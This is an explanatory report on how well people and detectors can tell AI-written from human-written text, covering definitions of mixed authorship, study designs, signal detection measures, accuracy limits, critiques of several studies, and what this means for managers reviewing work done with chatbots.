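# Recognising AI-written text: what people can detect and what that means for overseeing work done with AI

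## What does it mean to recognise AI-written text?

Recognising AI-written text means telling whether a text's author is a person or a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Suppose a manager at a delivery firm asks an employee for a report on late orders. She gives a chatbot a few notes, gets back two pages, changes some of the wording, signs the report and sends it. The manager assumes she wrote it and forwards it to a customer. Probably without noticing, he has made a source judgement, which is a decision about whether a person or a model wrote a text or part of it. The report is delegated output, meaning work that a person had a model produce and then passed on as their own or their organisation's.

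In Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education*, over half of employees said they had avoided revealing their use of AI and had presented AI-generated content as their own, and 66% had used AI output without evaluating it. Fortune's *Workers are lying less about AI* (2026) reports a survey of 2,037 working adults in the United States, in which 32.5% admitted to passing off AI-generated work as their own, down from 48.7% a year earlier. WalkMe, a software vendor, commissioned that survey, and both surveys capture only what people are willing to admit. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) cites an estimate that 33–46% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online task marketplace, used a language model for a paid summarising task.

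### How a language model writes

A language model writes in small pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. It uses the text so far to calculate how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The probabilities come from a network with a very large number of adjustable weights. Developers train the network to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, much of it written by people, using an algorithm that adjusts the weights to make the right token more probable. Further training, partly on people's ratings of answers, turns this predictor into an assistant that follows instructions.

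AI text is usually a new string of words, so in most cases a reader can't look for an original, as they could if they suspected plagiarism. Its sentences also look broadly like human sentences, because the model learned from human writing.

### What counts as AI-written

Strictly speaking, AI-generated text is text whose wording comes from a language model, with little or no change by a person. Much of what people write with a model is mixed text, in which some of the wording or ideas are the person's and some the model's. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, an essay on the mathematics of detection, describes several ways to produce it. One writer drafts an essay alone and asks the model only to correct the grammar. Another accepts a model's outline but writes every sentence. A third supplies the argument, has the model draft the text and then rewrites every paragraph. Schnell doubts that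 a single boundary can divide these cases, because who supplied the ideas, who chose the words and who revised them are separate questions. His own essay is mixed text, since an OpenAI model proposed early structures and wrote portions of early drafts, while Schnell chose the problem, corrected errors and rewrote most sections.

Usage logs suggest that people at work ask for editing more often than for new text. In *AI in the Enterprise*, the Microsoft researchers Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026) classified 175,274 prompts that people typed into the company's workplace assistant, Copilot, during one week of February 2026. Almost a quarter asked the assistant to edit text. Requests to refine content outnumbered requests to generate it in all nine occupational groups compared, by 35% to 15% in marketing and by 17% to 7% in software. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found a similar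 pattern in *How People Use ChatGPT*. Writing is the main use of ChatGPT for work, and according to Harvard's summary of the study, about two-thirds of those writing messages concern text that already exists. An edit can replace nearly all of the writer's words, so these logs are better evidence of how people use the models than of who worded the result.

Detection researchers have not agreed on a definition either. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues, 2026) reviews their literature, sorts it into five notions of AI-generated text, and adds two more. Each notion has one rule for dividing a text into segments and another for labelling each segment human or AI. Most start from the text's "genesis", a record of who or what produced each token and in response to which prompt. The membership and author-specific notions instead compare the wording with a collection of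 human writing.

Take this paragraph from the employee's report:

> Late deliveries rose by a third this spring, and six customers have complained to me. Most of the delayed orders passed through the northern depot, which lost two drivers in March. Depots across the industry often run short of drivers at that time of year. Moving one driver north from the southern depot would ease the problem at little cost.

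The employee typed the sentence about complaints herself. For the depot sentence, she wrote a rough note, asked the chatbot to word it better and used its wording unchanged. The chatbot added the industry remark when she asked it to continue. Earlier in the conversation, it had also suggested moving a driver, but she put that idea in her own words. The chatbot therefore wrote 30 of the 61 words.

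| Notion | What it labels as AI | Result for the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Document | The whole text, if the model's share of it reaches a threshold | Human at a threshold of 50%, AI at 10% |
| Boundary | Alternate passages, with a fixed number of switches between human and AI | The depot sentence and the industry remark, with two switches |
| Sentence | Each sentence in which the model's share reaches a threshold | The depot sentence and the industry remark |
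| Intent | AI sentences whose prompt breaks a policy (here: polishing only) | The industry remark |
| Content | AI sentences whose content breaks a policy (here: no main findings) | The depot sentence |
| Membership | Word sequences missing from a collection of human writing | Any sufficiently unusual phrase, whoever wrote it |
| Author-specific | Word sequences missing from the employee's earlier writing | Any phrase new to her, whoever wrote it |

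At document level, the label depends on the threshold. The chatbot's share of the paragraph is 49%, and under a 50% threshold one more word from it would change the label from human to AI. Dycke and colleagues consider thresholds between 10% and 50% typical, and they complain that researchers often don't state theirs. The boundary notion has a similar weakness. It allows only one switch, so the labelling that best fits the history marks everything after the complaints sentence as AI, including the recommendation the employee worded herself.

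Judging by intent and judging by content lead to opposite results for the same two sentences. A firm that permits polishing would accept the depot sentence and reject the industry remark, while a firm that wants people to word the main findings would do the reverse, because the industry remark is only background. None of the notions in the table would identify the recommendation as the chatbot's idea, because they all rely on the wording. Yet the manager might move a driver because of the recommendation, so this may well be the sentence whose origin he would most like to know.

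These notions are still useful. A platform looking for networks of propaganda bots can reasonably judge whole documents. A teacher who allows polishing needs something closer to the intent notion. The author-specific notion would suit a teacher who has a student's earlier essays. Dycke and colleagues could not test it, because most of their participants had written only one text without a model.

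Their data also show how finely human and AI writing can mix. They asked 99 people to write in an editor that logged every edit, prompt and model reply, and kept 362 texts. On average, a model produced 51% of the tokens, and authorship switched between person and model about 23 times in a text of some 460 words, or roughly once every 20 words. Participants had to use the model in most of the tasks, so the 51% doesn't show how much people ordinarily use one. The number of switches is more interesting, although the editor encouraged switching by letting people send any selected passage for revision.

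A reader who calls such a text "human" can be right under one notion and wrong under another. In Schnell's formal version, Z is the full history of a text, X is the finished text and Y is the label "human" or "AI". Researchers choose a rule g that turns the history into a label, so Y = g(Z), but the reader or program sees only X. A reader or program can become very good at guessing Y from X even if g has little to do with what the manager needs to find out.

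### The reader, the writer and the reviewer

In the delivery firm, three people may fail to recognise the chatbot's work. The customer is an outside reader and has only the finished text. The employee is the writer. She was there when the text was written and relies on source memory, which is memory of where an idea or sentence came from rather than of the idea or sentence itself. Experiments can test whether this memory is reliable. The manager is the reviewer, who must approve the report. Unlike the customer, he can ask the employee how she traced the delays to the northern depot and can send the report back.

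His task is a form of oversight, which means checking work before or after it takes effect, with the power to correct or stop it and someone answerable for the result. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define the oversight of AI systems more narrowly, as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system's operation and output and intervene when they need to reduce a risk. They distinguish a task layer, where people may work with the AI, from an oversight layer that watches over it. The employee and her chatbot belong to the task layer, and the manager should belong to the oversight layer. But an organisation has to assign people to this kind of oversight and train them for it. A manager who doesn't know that a chatbot took part is reviewing an employee rather than overseeing the AI, however carefully he reads.

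How much this ignorance matters is debatable. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets four conditions for effective oversight. The person needs the power to change the outcome, sufficient knowledge of the situation (which the paper calls epistemic access), control over their own actions, and intentions that fit the role. The paper is about high-risk AI systems, but the conditions also apply to office work. The manager can hold the report back and presumably wants it to be right, so the doubt is whether he knows enough. He does not need to know everything, and if he checked every statement against the records, he would catch an error whether a person or an AI had made it.

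Few managers check everything, and knowing that AI wrote a sentence is a reason to check it. An employee who writes that depots run short of drivers in spring has probably heard it from somebody. A model can write the same sentence because those words are likely to follow the text before them, and models still get facts wrong. A manager who thinks the claim comes from the employee's experience has less reason to ask for a source.

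The writer's failure comes earlier. If the employee later believes she knew about the driver shortage all along, she will vouch for it when the manager asks. She will also leave the remark out of her disclosure, meaning any statement that she used AI. An honest employee can mislead the manager in this way. The customer can't correct the report before it goes out. Customers' doubts and complaints are a check afterwards, but a customer who takes the report for careful human work has less reason to raise them.

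Answerability also depends on knowledge. Sterz and colleagues hold that power, knowledge and self-control together make a person morally responsible. A manager who approves what he does not understand may therefore be formally responsible but less morally responsible, though one could reply that he should have asked. Schnell accepts full responsibility for an essay with a mixed history. This is easier for him than for the manager because he knew that history and recorded it.

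Recognising the chatbot's wording would not show that the employee had done anything wrong. As Schnell points out, we need more than a resemblance to AI text to establish what a particular person did, and further evidence to show that they broke a rule.

### How common AI text is

In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a study by the Pew Research Center in the United States, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) examined a random sample of 10,000 English-language webpages from July 2026. One in ten showed significant signs of AI writing or heavy AI editing. Many webpages are older than ChatGPT, and among pages dated after OpenAI released it in November 2022, the share was 35%. In samples from 2026, the signs appeared on around one in ten .com pages, 4.6% of .org pages and about 1% of .edu and .gov pages.

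These figures come from an AI detector, software that estimates from the text alone whether a model wrote it. The detector, Open Pangram, scores each page from 0 for fully human to 1 for fully AI, and Pew Research Center counted every page that scored 0.2 or more. This criterion is close to the document notion with a low threshold, and it includes pages that a person wrote and a model then edited. The detector also flagged about 1% of pages from 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT existed. If that error rate has held, about one in ten of the pages it flagged in July 2026 is a false alarm that inflates the estimate, though any AI pages it missed would lower it.

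As a check, Pew ran 62,370 pages through the same company's commercial detector, and the two detectors agreed on 96% of them. Much of this agreement could be due to chance, because two detectors will agree on most pages if humans wrote most of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.61. This implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 90% of pages. Still, both detectors gave similar overall shares and a similar upward trend, and errors about single pages matter less to a total than they would to a person suspected of using AI.

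The 35% figure calls for more caution than the one in ten, because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date that Pew could read, and those pages are not a random subset of the web. However, Pew cites a separate study of the Internet Archive that used a different method and also found 35% for newly published websites. Pages behind paywalls and logins are probably under-represented in all of Pew's samples. A report that goes from an employee to a manager to a customer would not normally reach a public web archive, so surveys of what employees admit to are more relevant evidence about delegated work, despite their faults.

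## How is the ability to recognise AI text measured?

To measure how well people recognise AI text, researchers need texts whose origin they know, a question to put to readers and a rule for scoring the answers. Studies differ on all three, so a result such as "59% correct" is hard to interpret without knowing how the study was designed.

### The main designs

In the most common design, readers see one text at a time and judge whether a person or a model wrote it. *TURING* (Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,164 such judgements from 214 people and kept 7,943 after quality checks. Its 500 texts covered ten genres, and half were AI-generated. A careful study also prevents readers from using the topic to guess who wrote a text. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) pairs each of its 30 human articles with an AI article that has the same title and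 subtitle. Readers label each article, rate their confidence from 1 to 5, highlight the clues they used and write a paragraph of explanation. This is expensive, but it makes it likely that they read the articles.

Measured accuracy also depends on which answers readers can choose from. Guessing between "human" and "AI" is right half the time if the set has equal numbers of each. *LLM or Human?* (2026), a study of research abstracts, added a third option, human text that a model had edited, which lowers the guessing rate to one third. Of 32 judgements on purely human abstracts, 14 were "human", 15 were "edited" and 3 were "AI". There is no way to know how many of those 15 would have been "human" if readers had only had two options.

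In a paired design, readers see one human text and one AI-generated text and have to say which is which. Because every pair contains one of each, a general tendency to answer "human" can't affect the score, but researchers still have to vary the order in case readers favour the first text. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, gave 3,824 people one pair each. The texts were short answers to questions about social situations such as a lie or a misunderstanding, and the researchers used only correct answers so that mistakes would not reveal the author. Half the readers had to find the AI answer and half the human one. The two tasks are logically the same, but with answers by GPT-5, readers did clearly better when looking for the AI. Paired designs also suit experiments on learning. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) divided 254 Czech speakers into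 a group that was told after each pair whether they were right and a group that was told only at the end.

A certainty slider replaces the yes-or-no answer with a scale, for instance from "certainly machine" to "certainly human". It records how sure readers are, so researchers can check whether they rank AI texts as more AI-like than human ones even if they rarely commit to an answer. The usual summary is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher AI rating than a randomly chosen human text. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) cites an AUC of 0.82 for people judging German chat messages of only 25 words.

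None of these tasks fits mixed text well. In *Real or Fake Text?*, Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) had students read ten-sentence passages that began with human writing and, in about nine cases out of ten, switched to a model's continuation. Sentences appeared one by one, and students had to stop at the first one that seemed AI-generated. They earned five points for the exact sentence, lost a point for each sentence of delay, and earned nothing for stopping too early. Students chose the exact sentence 23.4% of the time, compared with about 10% for random guessing. But because late answers could still earn points, a student who always chose the last sentence would average 1.5 points a round without reading, compared with 1.3 for random guessing. Some students noticed this, and the researchers had to filter out their rounds. The design also allows only one switch per passage, far fewer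 than in the logged texts of Dycke and colleagues.

All of these readers know that AI is the subject, but the manager at the delivery firm had no such hint. Zhu and Molnar studied unprompted suspicion by showing more than 1,300 people AI-generated messages, such as an emailed apology, in an experiment described by the University of Michigan. They told one group nothing about the author and told the others that it was a person, an AI or could be either. If the uninformed group reacts like the group told that the author was a person, its members probably didn't suspect AI. Researchers can also look for suspicions that people voice unprompted, as *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) does in Amazon book reviews. But nobody knows for certain who wrote those books, so researchers can't tell which suspicions are correct.

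Testing whether writers remember which ideas and wording came from AI needs a different design. In *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025), 184 people came up with five ideas for each of eight problems and then wrote a sentence about each idea. A chatbot helped with the ideas, the sentences, both or neither. A week later, the participants saw 40 sentences from their own session and 20 new ones. They said whether they remembered working on each one and, if so, where the idea and the wording had come from. The new sentences make it possible to separate remembering an item from remembering its source. The test does not measure how well people recognise AI writing in other people's texts.

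### Turning answers into scores

Two figures describe a reader who judges one text at a time. The detection rate is the share of AI-generated texts that the reader calls AI. The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that the reader wrongly calls AI. Accuracy, the share of all judgements that are right, combines them. When half the texts are AI-generated,

accuracy = ½ × (detection rate + 1 − false positive rate).

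A hypothetical reader labels 55% of the AI texts and 37% of the human texts as AI. She is right about 55% of the AI texts and 63% of the human texts, so her accuracy is 59% if there are equal numbers of each.

Accuracy mixes two things, how different the texts seem to a reader and how ready the reader is to say "AI". Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for decisions under uncertainty, separates them. It assumes that each text gives the reader an impression of being more or less AI-like. The impressions from human texts form one bell curve and those from AI texts another, of equal width, and the two overlap. The reader says "AI" whenever the impression passes a personal threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations:

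d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false positive rate).

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. For the invented reader, z(55%) is 0.13 and z(37%) is −0.33, which gives a d′ of about 0.46. A d′ of 0 would mean she couldn't tell the texts apart at all.

Her response bias, c, measures how far she leans towards one answer, and is calculated as c = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false positive rate)]. With "AI" as the positive answer, c is zero for a reader who leans neither way and positive for one who leans towards "human". Hers is 0.10, so she leans slightly towards "human". *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content* (2025) derives the same two measures for social media posts from readers' ratings of how likely each post was to be AI-made.

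A second invented reader says "AI" only when he is nearly sure. He catches 20% of the AI texts but mislabels only 2% of the human ones as AI.

| Measure | Ready to say "AI" | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 55% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 37% | 2% |
| Accuracy on a balanced set | 59% | 59% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.46 | 1.21 |
| Response bias (c) | 0.10 | 1.45 |
| Expected accuracy when choosing between two texts | 63% | 80% |
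| Share of flagged texts that are AI, if 50% of all texts are | 60% | 91% |
| Share of flagged texts that are AI, if 10% of all texts are | 14% | 53% |

Both readers score 59% for accuracy, but the cautious one is much better at distinguishing AI text from human text. A study that reports only accuracy would miss this difference, because the cautious reader's strict threshold for calling a text AI-written lowers their score.

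The table also shows why readers score higher on paired choices than on single texts. With two texts to compare, a reader has twice the evidence and needs no threshold. Under the bell-curve assumptions, the expected score on paired choices is the share of the standard bell curve below d′/√2, so the first reader's 59% becomes 63% without any gain in skill. For the same reason, researchers who calculate d′ from paired choices usually divide the result by √2 to make it comparable with d′ for single texts. Zhao and colleagues did not, so their readers' d′ for GPT-5 answers, 0.77 when looking for the AI answer and 0.27 when looking for the human one, would be about 0.54 and 0.19 on the single-text scale.

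In a small sample, a reader may identify every AI text, which makes the detection rate 100% and z infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of live chat, uses a common correction: it adds 0.5 to the number of "AI" answers and 1 to the number of texts before dividing. Ten out of ten then becomes 10.5 out of 11, or 95%. With very few judgements, the correction limits the score. Zhao and colleagues calculated d′ separately for each pair of answers, from four judgements in each order, so even perfect readers could not have scored above 2.56. GPT-5, which also took the test as a reader, scored about 2 against this maximum.

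The manager needs to know how likely a report he suspects is to be AI-generated. Accuracy and d′ don't measure this, because it also depends on the base rate, the share of AI-generated texts among all those he reads. If he receives 1,000 reports, 100 of them AI-generated, and judges them like the first reader, he flags 55 of the AI reports and 333 of the 900 human ones. Only about 14% of the 388 reports he flags are AI-generated. With the cautious reader's threshold, he would flag 38 reports and be right about 20 of them. He would be 90% accurate if he called every report human without reading any, so accuracy is a poor measure to quote when the base rate is far from half.

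Even a very accurate judge can be wrong about most of the texts they flag when AI text is rare. Schnell gives the example of a detector that catches 95% of AI essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If half the essays are AI-generated, 95% of its flags are right, but if 1% are, only about 16% of its flags are right.

### The ceiling on accuracy

Even a skilled reader can't always tell who wrote a text, because some texts could have come from either a person or a model. Suppose people and a model could write only three different reports. People write report A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, while the model writes A 20% of the time, B 30% and C 50%. The best strategy is to call A human and C AI, and to toss a coin for B. If half the reports come from people and half from the model, this strategy is right 65% of the time.

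The general limit depends on the total variation distance (TV) between the two distributions, meaning the probabilities with which each source produces every possible text. To calculate it, take the difference between the two probabilities for each text, ignore the signs, add up the differences and halve the total. In the example, the differences are 30, 0 and 30 percentage points, so TV is 0.3. Identical distributions have a TV of 0, and distributions with no text in common have a TV of 1. With equal numbers of human and AI texts,

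best possible accuracy = ½ × (1 + TV),

which gives 65% again. The formula holds because the best reader always picks the likelier source and so errs only as often as the less likely source wrote the text. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) gives the same limit in another form: the detection rate can exceed the false positive rate by at most TV.

TV can't be calculated for real prose, because nobody can list every possible report with its probabilities. It also has no single value. Schnell points out that a schoolchild in an exam and a scientist writing in a second language have different distributions, and that a model's distribution changes with its version and its prompt. Each ceiling therefore applies only to a particular kind of human writing and a particular way of using a model.

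Longer texts usually raise the highest accuracy a reader could reach, because small differences accumulate. Suppose a turn of phrase appears in 60% of a model's sentences and 40% of a person's, independently from one sentence to the next. A reader who has only this clue is right 60% of the time after one sentence. If the reader judges each sentence separately and goes with the majority of those judgments, accuracy rises to about 68% after five sentences and 85% after 25. TV rises from 0.2 for one sentence to about 0.7 for 25, although the individual sentences are no easier to tell apart.

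The closer AI text is to human text, the more of it a detector needs. According to *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026), the length needed for a given error rate grows with the inverse square of the average difference per word, so if a new model halves that difference, the detector needs four times as much text. Neighbouring words also depend on each other, so 400 words contain less evidence than 400 independent clues would. A theorem in *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) has a similar consequence for mixed text. When half of the AI text is human-like, the evidence in its bound builds up a quarter as fast.

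Schnell adds that a longer text isn't always easier to recognise as AI-written. Extending a text can't make the best reader worse at recognising it, because that reader could ignore the extra words. But if a model matched a kind of human writing exactly, the total variation distance (TV) between the two would be zero at any length.

### Why chance performance doesn't prove that texts are indistinguishable

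A reader's score sets a minimum for TV. The invented reader's rates differ by 18 points, so TV for her texts is at least 0.18, but it could be far higher. People in the study by Kalashnikova and colleagues were right about 59% of the time, which implies the same minimum. Two AI detectors reached 88% on the same collection, which raises the minimum to about 0.76 and shows that the readers missed most of the evidence in the texts.

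Zhao and colleagues designed their study around this distinction, calling the information in the text "encoding" and a reader's use of it "readout". A simple statistical model compared the two answers in each pair on features such as length, punctuation and typing errors. It picked out the human answer 98.3% of the time against GPT-4 and 92.5% against GPT-5. Human readers did far worse, although the model had learned from labelled examples while each person made one judgement without practice. The model's accuracy shows that the readers' poorer results weren't due to a lack of detectable differences between the answers.

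A score reliably below chance also shows that a reader can detect a difference between human and AI text. When GPT-4 had to pick the human answer, its d′ was −1.11. It relied on length, which did distinguish the answers, but it took the longer ones for human when they were usually its own. Laubrock points out that a bias towards answering "human" can't produce such a result, because it shifts the threshold equally for all texts. To do reliably worse than chance, a reader has to notice a real difference and interpret it the wrong way round. In a group average, these readers can cancel out others who interpret it correctly, making the group appear unable to detect any difference.

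A finding of "no better than chance" sometimes mainly reflects a small sample or a strict statistical test. In *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, Ramos (2026) reviewed 30 studies of text, images and voices from 2025 and 2026 and found them too varied to combine. Accuracy ranged from 28%, for 20 instructors judging translations, to 100%, for two poetry critics. Ramos concludes that people in general do not reliably beat chance, and only two of the 24 results on text had a confidence interval entirely above 50%. But he calculated every interval from the number of readers, regardless of how many texts each one judged. In one study, two raters of application statements scored 97% and 99%, yet by Ramos's method the interval for their average starts at about 33%, so their result does not count as better than chance. These two raters were plainly not guessing, although a study with so few readers can't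 show how well the public would do.

### Three studies with design faults

Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) conclude in *Can Humans Tell?* that people cannot tell AI-written news from human-written news. On their website, JudgeGPT, people read news fragments and used one slider to rate whether a machine or a person was the author and another to rate whether the news was fake or legitimate. Keeping these questions separate is a strength, since who wrote a text does not determine whether it is true. Across 2,318 judgements, the average source ratings for human and machine fragments did not differ significantly.

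However, about 98% of the fragments were machine-made. If the judgements were spread evenly, only about 46 were of human writing, and a comparison with such a small group would detect only a fairly large difference. Loth and colleagues explain that they mainly wanted to compare models with one another, which is a sensible use of this design, and they acknowledge that a balanced set would be better. They also argue that the result holds for the human fragments alone. But those fragments can only show how often readers mistake human writing for AI writing, which isn't enough to establish whether they can tell the two apart.

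The average ratings for the six models were between 0.44 and 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper treats 0.5 as chance, but an average rating of 0.5 is not the same as 50% accuracy. It could result from all readers putting the slider in the middle, or from half being certain that a machine wrote the text and half being certain that a person did. Such ratings can measure recognition only when compared with ratings of enough human texts.

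The counts are also inconsistent. The paper reports 1,054 participants who each judged at least five fragments, which would make at least 5,270 judgements rather than 2,318. Its comparison of the six models implies 2,355 judgements of machine text, more than the whole dataset contains. The main test's effect size, 0.04, fits two groups of about equal size, but with a 98-to-2 split the same test result would correspond to an effect of about 0.13. These may be reporting errors, but until someone explains them, the study is weak evidence in either direction. It is also dated, because its newest model is GPT-4o and several of the others are small models from 2023 and early 2024.

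*Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026) tests whether a warning leads people to submit texts that seem more human. Tabach had 21 people write opinion pieces about remote work with access to a chatbot, and warned 12 of them that an AI detection tool would analyse the result. Each of 251 judges then saw pairs with one text from a warned writer and one from an unwarned writer, and chose the one "written by a human". The judges picked the warned writer's text in 54.13% of 1,999 choices. This percentage is easy to misread as the judges' accuracy, but the majority of pairs had no right answer, because every writer had the chatbot and most had pasted at least one of its replies almost word for word.

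Even for that question the evidence is thin. Tabach gives a probability of 0.000243 that guessing would produce a split at least this uneven, but the calculation treats the 1,999 choices as independent. Tabach acknowledges that these choices came from only 41 texts and that each judge made about eight choices. Judges picked some texts 30% of the time and others 76%, a much wider spread than the eight points between the two groups. One warned writer never sent the chatbot a message, and judges picked that writer's two texts 72% and 76% of the time. Without this writer the share falls to 52.1%, and the same calculation on the remaining 1,821 choices gives a probability of about 0.07, which most researchers would not call significant. The study's best hint that judges can recognise human writing comes from these two texts by one person.

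The most quotable of the three figures is that 48% of workers fail to spot AI text. It comes from Resume Now, a company that sells CV-writing software, which surveyed 1,006 employed US adults in February 2026. Respondents saw two "nearly identical" workplace messages and chose the one they thought AI had written. Just over half (52%) chose correctly.

With so many respondents, the 52% is accurate to within about three points, but only for this one pair of messages. Answers varied a lot between Tabach's texts, so a different pair might have given 30% or 80%. Resume Now doesn't name the model or the prompt, and choosing nearly identical messages makes a result near 50% likely. The survey doesn't measure how often workers recognise AI text in the messages they actually receive.

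After choosing, 21% of respondents were very confident that they were right and 53% were somewhat confident. Resume Now combines these into 74% who "say they can identify" AI content, though the question was only about that one choice. WICPA's *Workplace survey* (2026), a news item from an association of accountants in Wisconsin, reports that 74% were confident in their wrong answers. But the 74% is a share of all respondents, including those who answered correctly, and the original report doesn't break confidence down by whether the answer was right.

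### A checklist for reading a study

- Prompts: did the researchers accept the model's default style or ask for something more human? In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2026), prompts that spelled out the differences partly closed the gap between human and AI text in over half the cases.
- Models: which versions wrote the texts, and do people still use them?
- Length: how much did readers actually see? Tabach's writers produced 200 to 400 words, but in about three quarters of the choices the judges read only a 150-word preview.
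- Number of texts: how many different texts and writers were there? Lancaster University (2026) has 7,066 sets of answers to one of its online tests, all about the same 15 hotel reviews.
- Readers: who were they, and how many? The 19 annotators in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* averaged 87.6%, far above most results for the general public.
- Incentives: did readers have a reason to try? In the study by Dugan and colleagues, students whose course credit depended on their score improved with practice and those with a fixed reward didn't, though the first group also had a detailed guide.
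- Base rate: what share of the texts was AI-generated, did readers know it, and how does it compare with the share where the result will be used?

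## How often are ordinary readers right?

In TURING, the largest recent study with equal numbers of human and AI texts, readers were right about 59% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The 214 participants knew they were looking for AI-generated texts among a set of 500. Kalashnikova and colleagues kept 7,943 of their judgements, or about 37 per person and 16 per text.

The readers leaned slightly towards answering "human". Because there were equal numbers of AI and human texts, they correctly identified somewhat fewer than 59% of the AI texts and somewhat more than 59% of the human ones.

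Readers were more accurate with structured and factual formats than with more complex genres, and their accuracy also depended on which model had written the text. These differences are less certain than the overall figure because they are based on fewer texts. If the texts were split equally among the ten genres, each genre had only about 50, with half written by humans and even fewer by any one model.

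Readers' personal characteristics also affected their accuracy, although age did not. Readers could justify an answer by choosing from a list of descriptions, but doing so made very little difference to their accuracy. Practice improved it by only 0.1–0.2%, which Kalashnikova and colleagues call practically negligible.

A report on late orders is closer to a factual format than to a story, so the manager at the delivery firm might do a little better than 59% if asked to look for AI text.

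### Short stories and poems

Fiction has produced some of the lowest scores. *Bot or not* (Sears and Weisberg, 2026) reports three experiments with short stories, two of which tested recognition. The 905 participants in those two, recruited through Prolific, each read one story by a person and one by ChatGPT and guessed who had written which. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*, both stories had the same theme, so readers could not rely on the subject. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) gives the results as 39% correct in one experiment and 52% in the other.

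Sears and Weisberg conclude that readers were no better than chance. This is true of both experiments, but the 39% in one of them is well below chance. If the 905 people were split about evenly between the experiments, guessing would produce a share that low less than once in 100,000 attempts. Many readers in that experiment probably noticed a difference between the stories but took the AI's story for the human one. The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) mentions only the lower figure, as "four in 10", and applies it to nearly 2,000 participants, although fewer than half that number had tried to identify an author.

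In the remaining experiment, 1,682 adults each rated the quality of one of six stories and how engaging it was. People had written three of the stories, and ChatGPT had written the other three on comparable themes. The researchers told half the readers that a person had written the story and the other half that ChatGPT had, whether or not this was true. Readers rated the AI stories 6% higher for quality and 8% more engaging. Believing that a person was the author raised the ratings by about 3%, so AI stories labelled as human-written got the highest ratings. Readers with a more positive view of AI tended to give higher ratings to stories labelled as AI-written.

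The ratings and guesses suggest why readers might do worse than chance. Someone who enjoys the AI story more, and expects people to write better fiction than machines, will pick the AI story as the human one. Weisberg gave the press a similar explanation, saying that people underestimate what AI can do because they think creative writing requires emotional understanding and lived experience. But different people did the rating and the guessing, so the link is an inference. This explanation also doesn't account for why readers in the other experiment scored 52%.

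Much more evidence supports the effect of the label than the preference for AI stories. PsyPost describes sixteen experiments in which 27,491 participants consistently gave creative writing lower ratings when they thought a machine had written it. This held for poetry and prose, first-person and third-person narration, and stories about people, aliens and robots. The subject may still matter a little, since Appel, Malecki and colleagues cite an experiment in which the label had a smaller effect on science fiction than on stories set in the present.

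The finding that readers preferred AI stories comes from only three stories of each kind, so one dull human story could account for much of the difference. Appel and colleagues compared 200 stories and got the opposite result, with readers less absorbed in ChatGPT's stories than in students' stories. With that many stories, a few unusual ones are less likely to have decided the outcome. It seems too early to conclude that readers generally prefer AI fiction.

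Readers of poetry have made a similar mistake. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites a study in which readers told AI poems from human ones with 46.6% accuracy and rated the AI poems higher for rhythm and beauty. Smithsonian Magazine identifies the model as ChatGPT-3.5 and quotes a reader who objected that a T. S. Eliot poem made no sense and didn't come from someone with feelings.

Max Read, in *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, argues that such readers can see that the two kinds of poem differ but don't know which style is the AI's. He thinks the problem is especially bad in poetry, because regular readers and novices have such different ideas of what is good or even coherent. That is plausible for the reader of Eliot. Read also suggests that most people can tell AI text from human text in many contexts, but a score of 46.6% isn't enough to support this. A group that mostly guessed,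 with a minority who confidently mistook difficult poems for AI output, would get the same score.

Other readers have done well with fiction. In a Hungarian study that Ramos includes in his review, 576 adults judged whether a person or an AI had written narrative texts and were right in 66% of cases, which is unlikely to be luck with that many readers.

### From lecturers to surgeons

Many of the studies in Ramos's review tested people who read a particular kind of document for a living. The table lists some of these studies and includes results for some members of the public as a comparison.

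| Readers | Number | Texts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| University lecturers | 63 | Excerpts resembling German theses | Right about 57% of AI texts and 64% of human texts |
| Trainee teachers | 60 | Essays in the style of 17-year-olds | 49.9% correct |
| Psychologists and psychotherapists | 45 | Answers to mental-health questions in a newspaper | Could not distinguish them |
| Journal reviewers in shoulder and elbow surgery | 8 | Research abstracts | Had difficulty |
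| Oral and maxillofacial surgeons | 20 | Full research manuscripts | 54% correct |
| Medical school admissions readers | 17 | Personal statements | 56% correct |
| Physicians and medical students | 128 | Exam questions on medical imaging | Not above chance |
| Radiologists and other doctors | 5 | Reports on spine scans | 78% correct |
| Security professionals | 21 | Phishing content | 57% correct |
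| Online consumers | 151 | Restaurant reviews | 53.2% correct |

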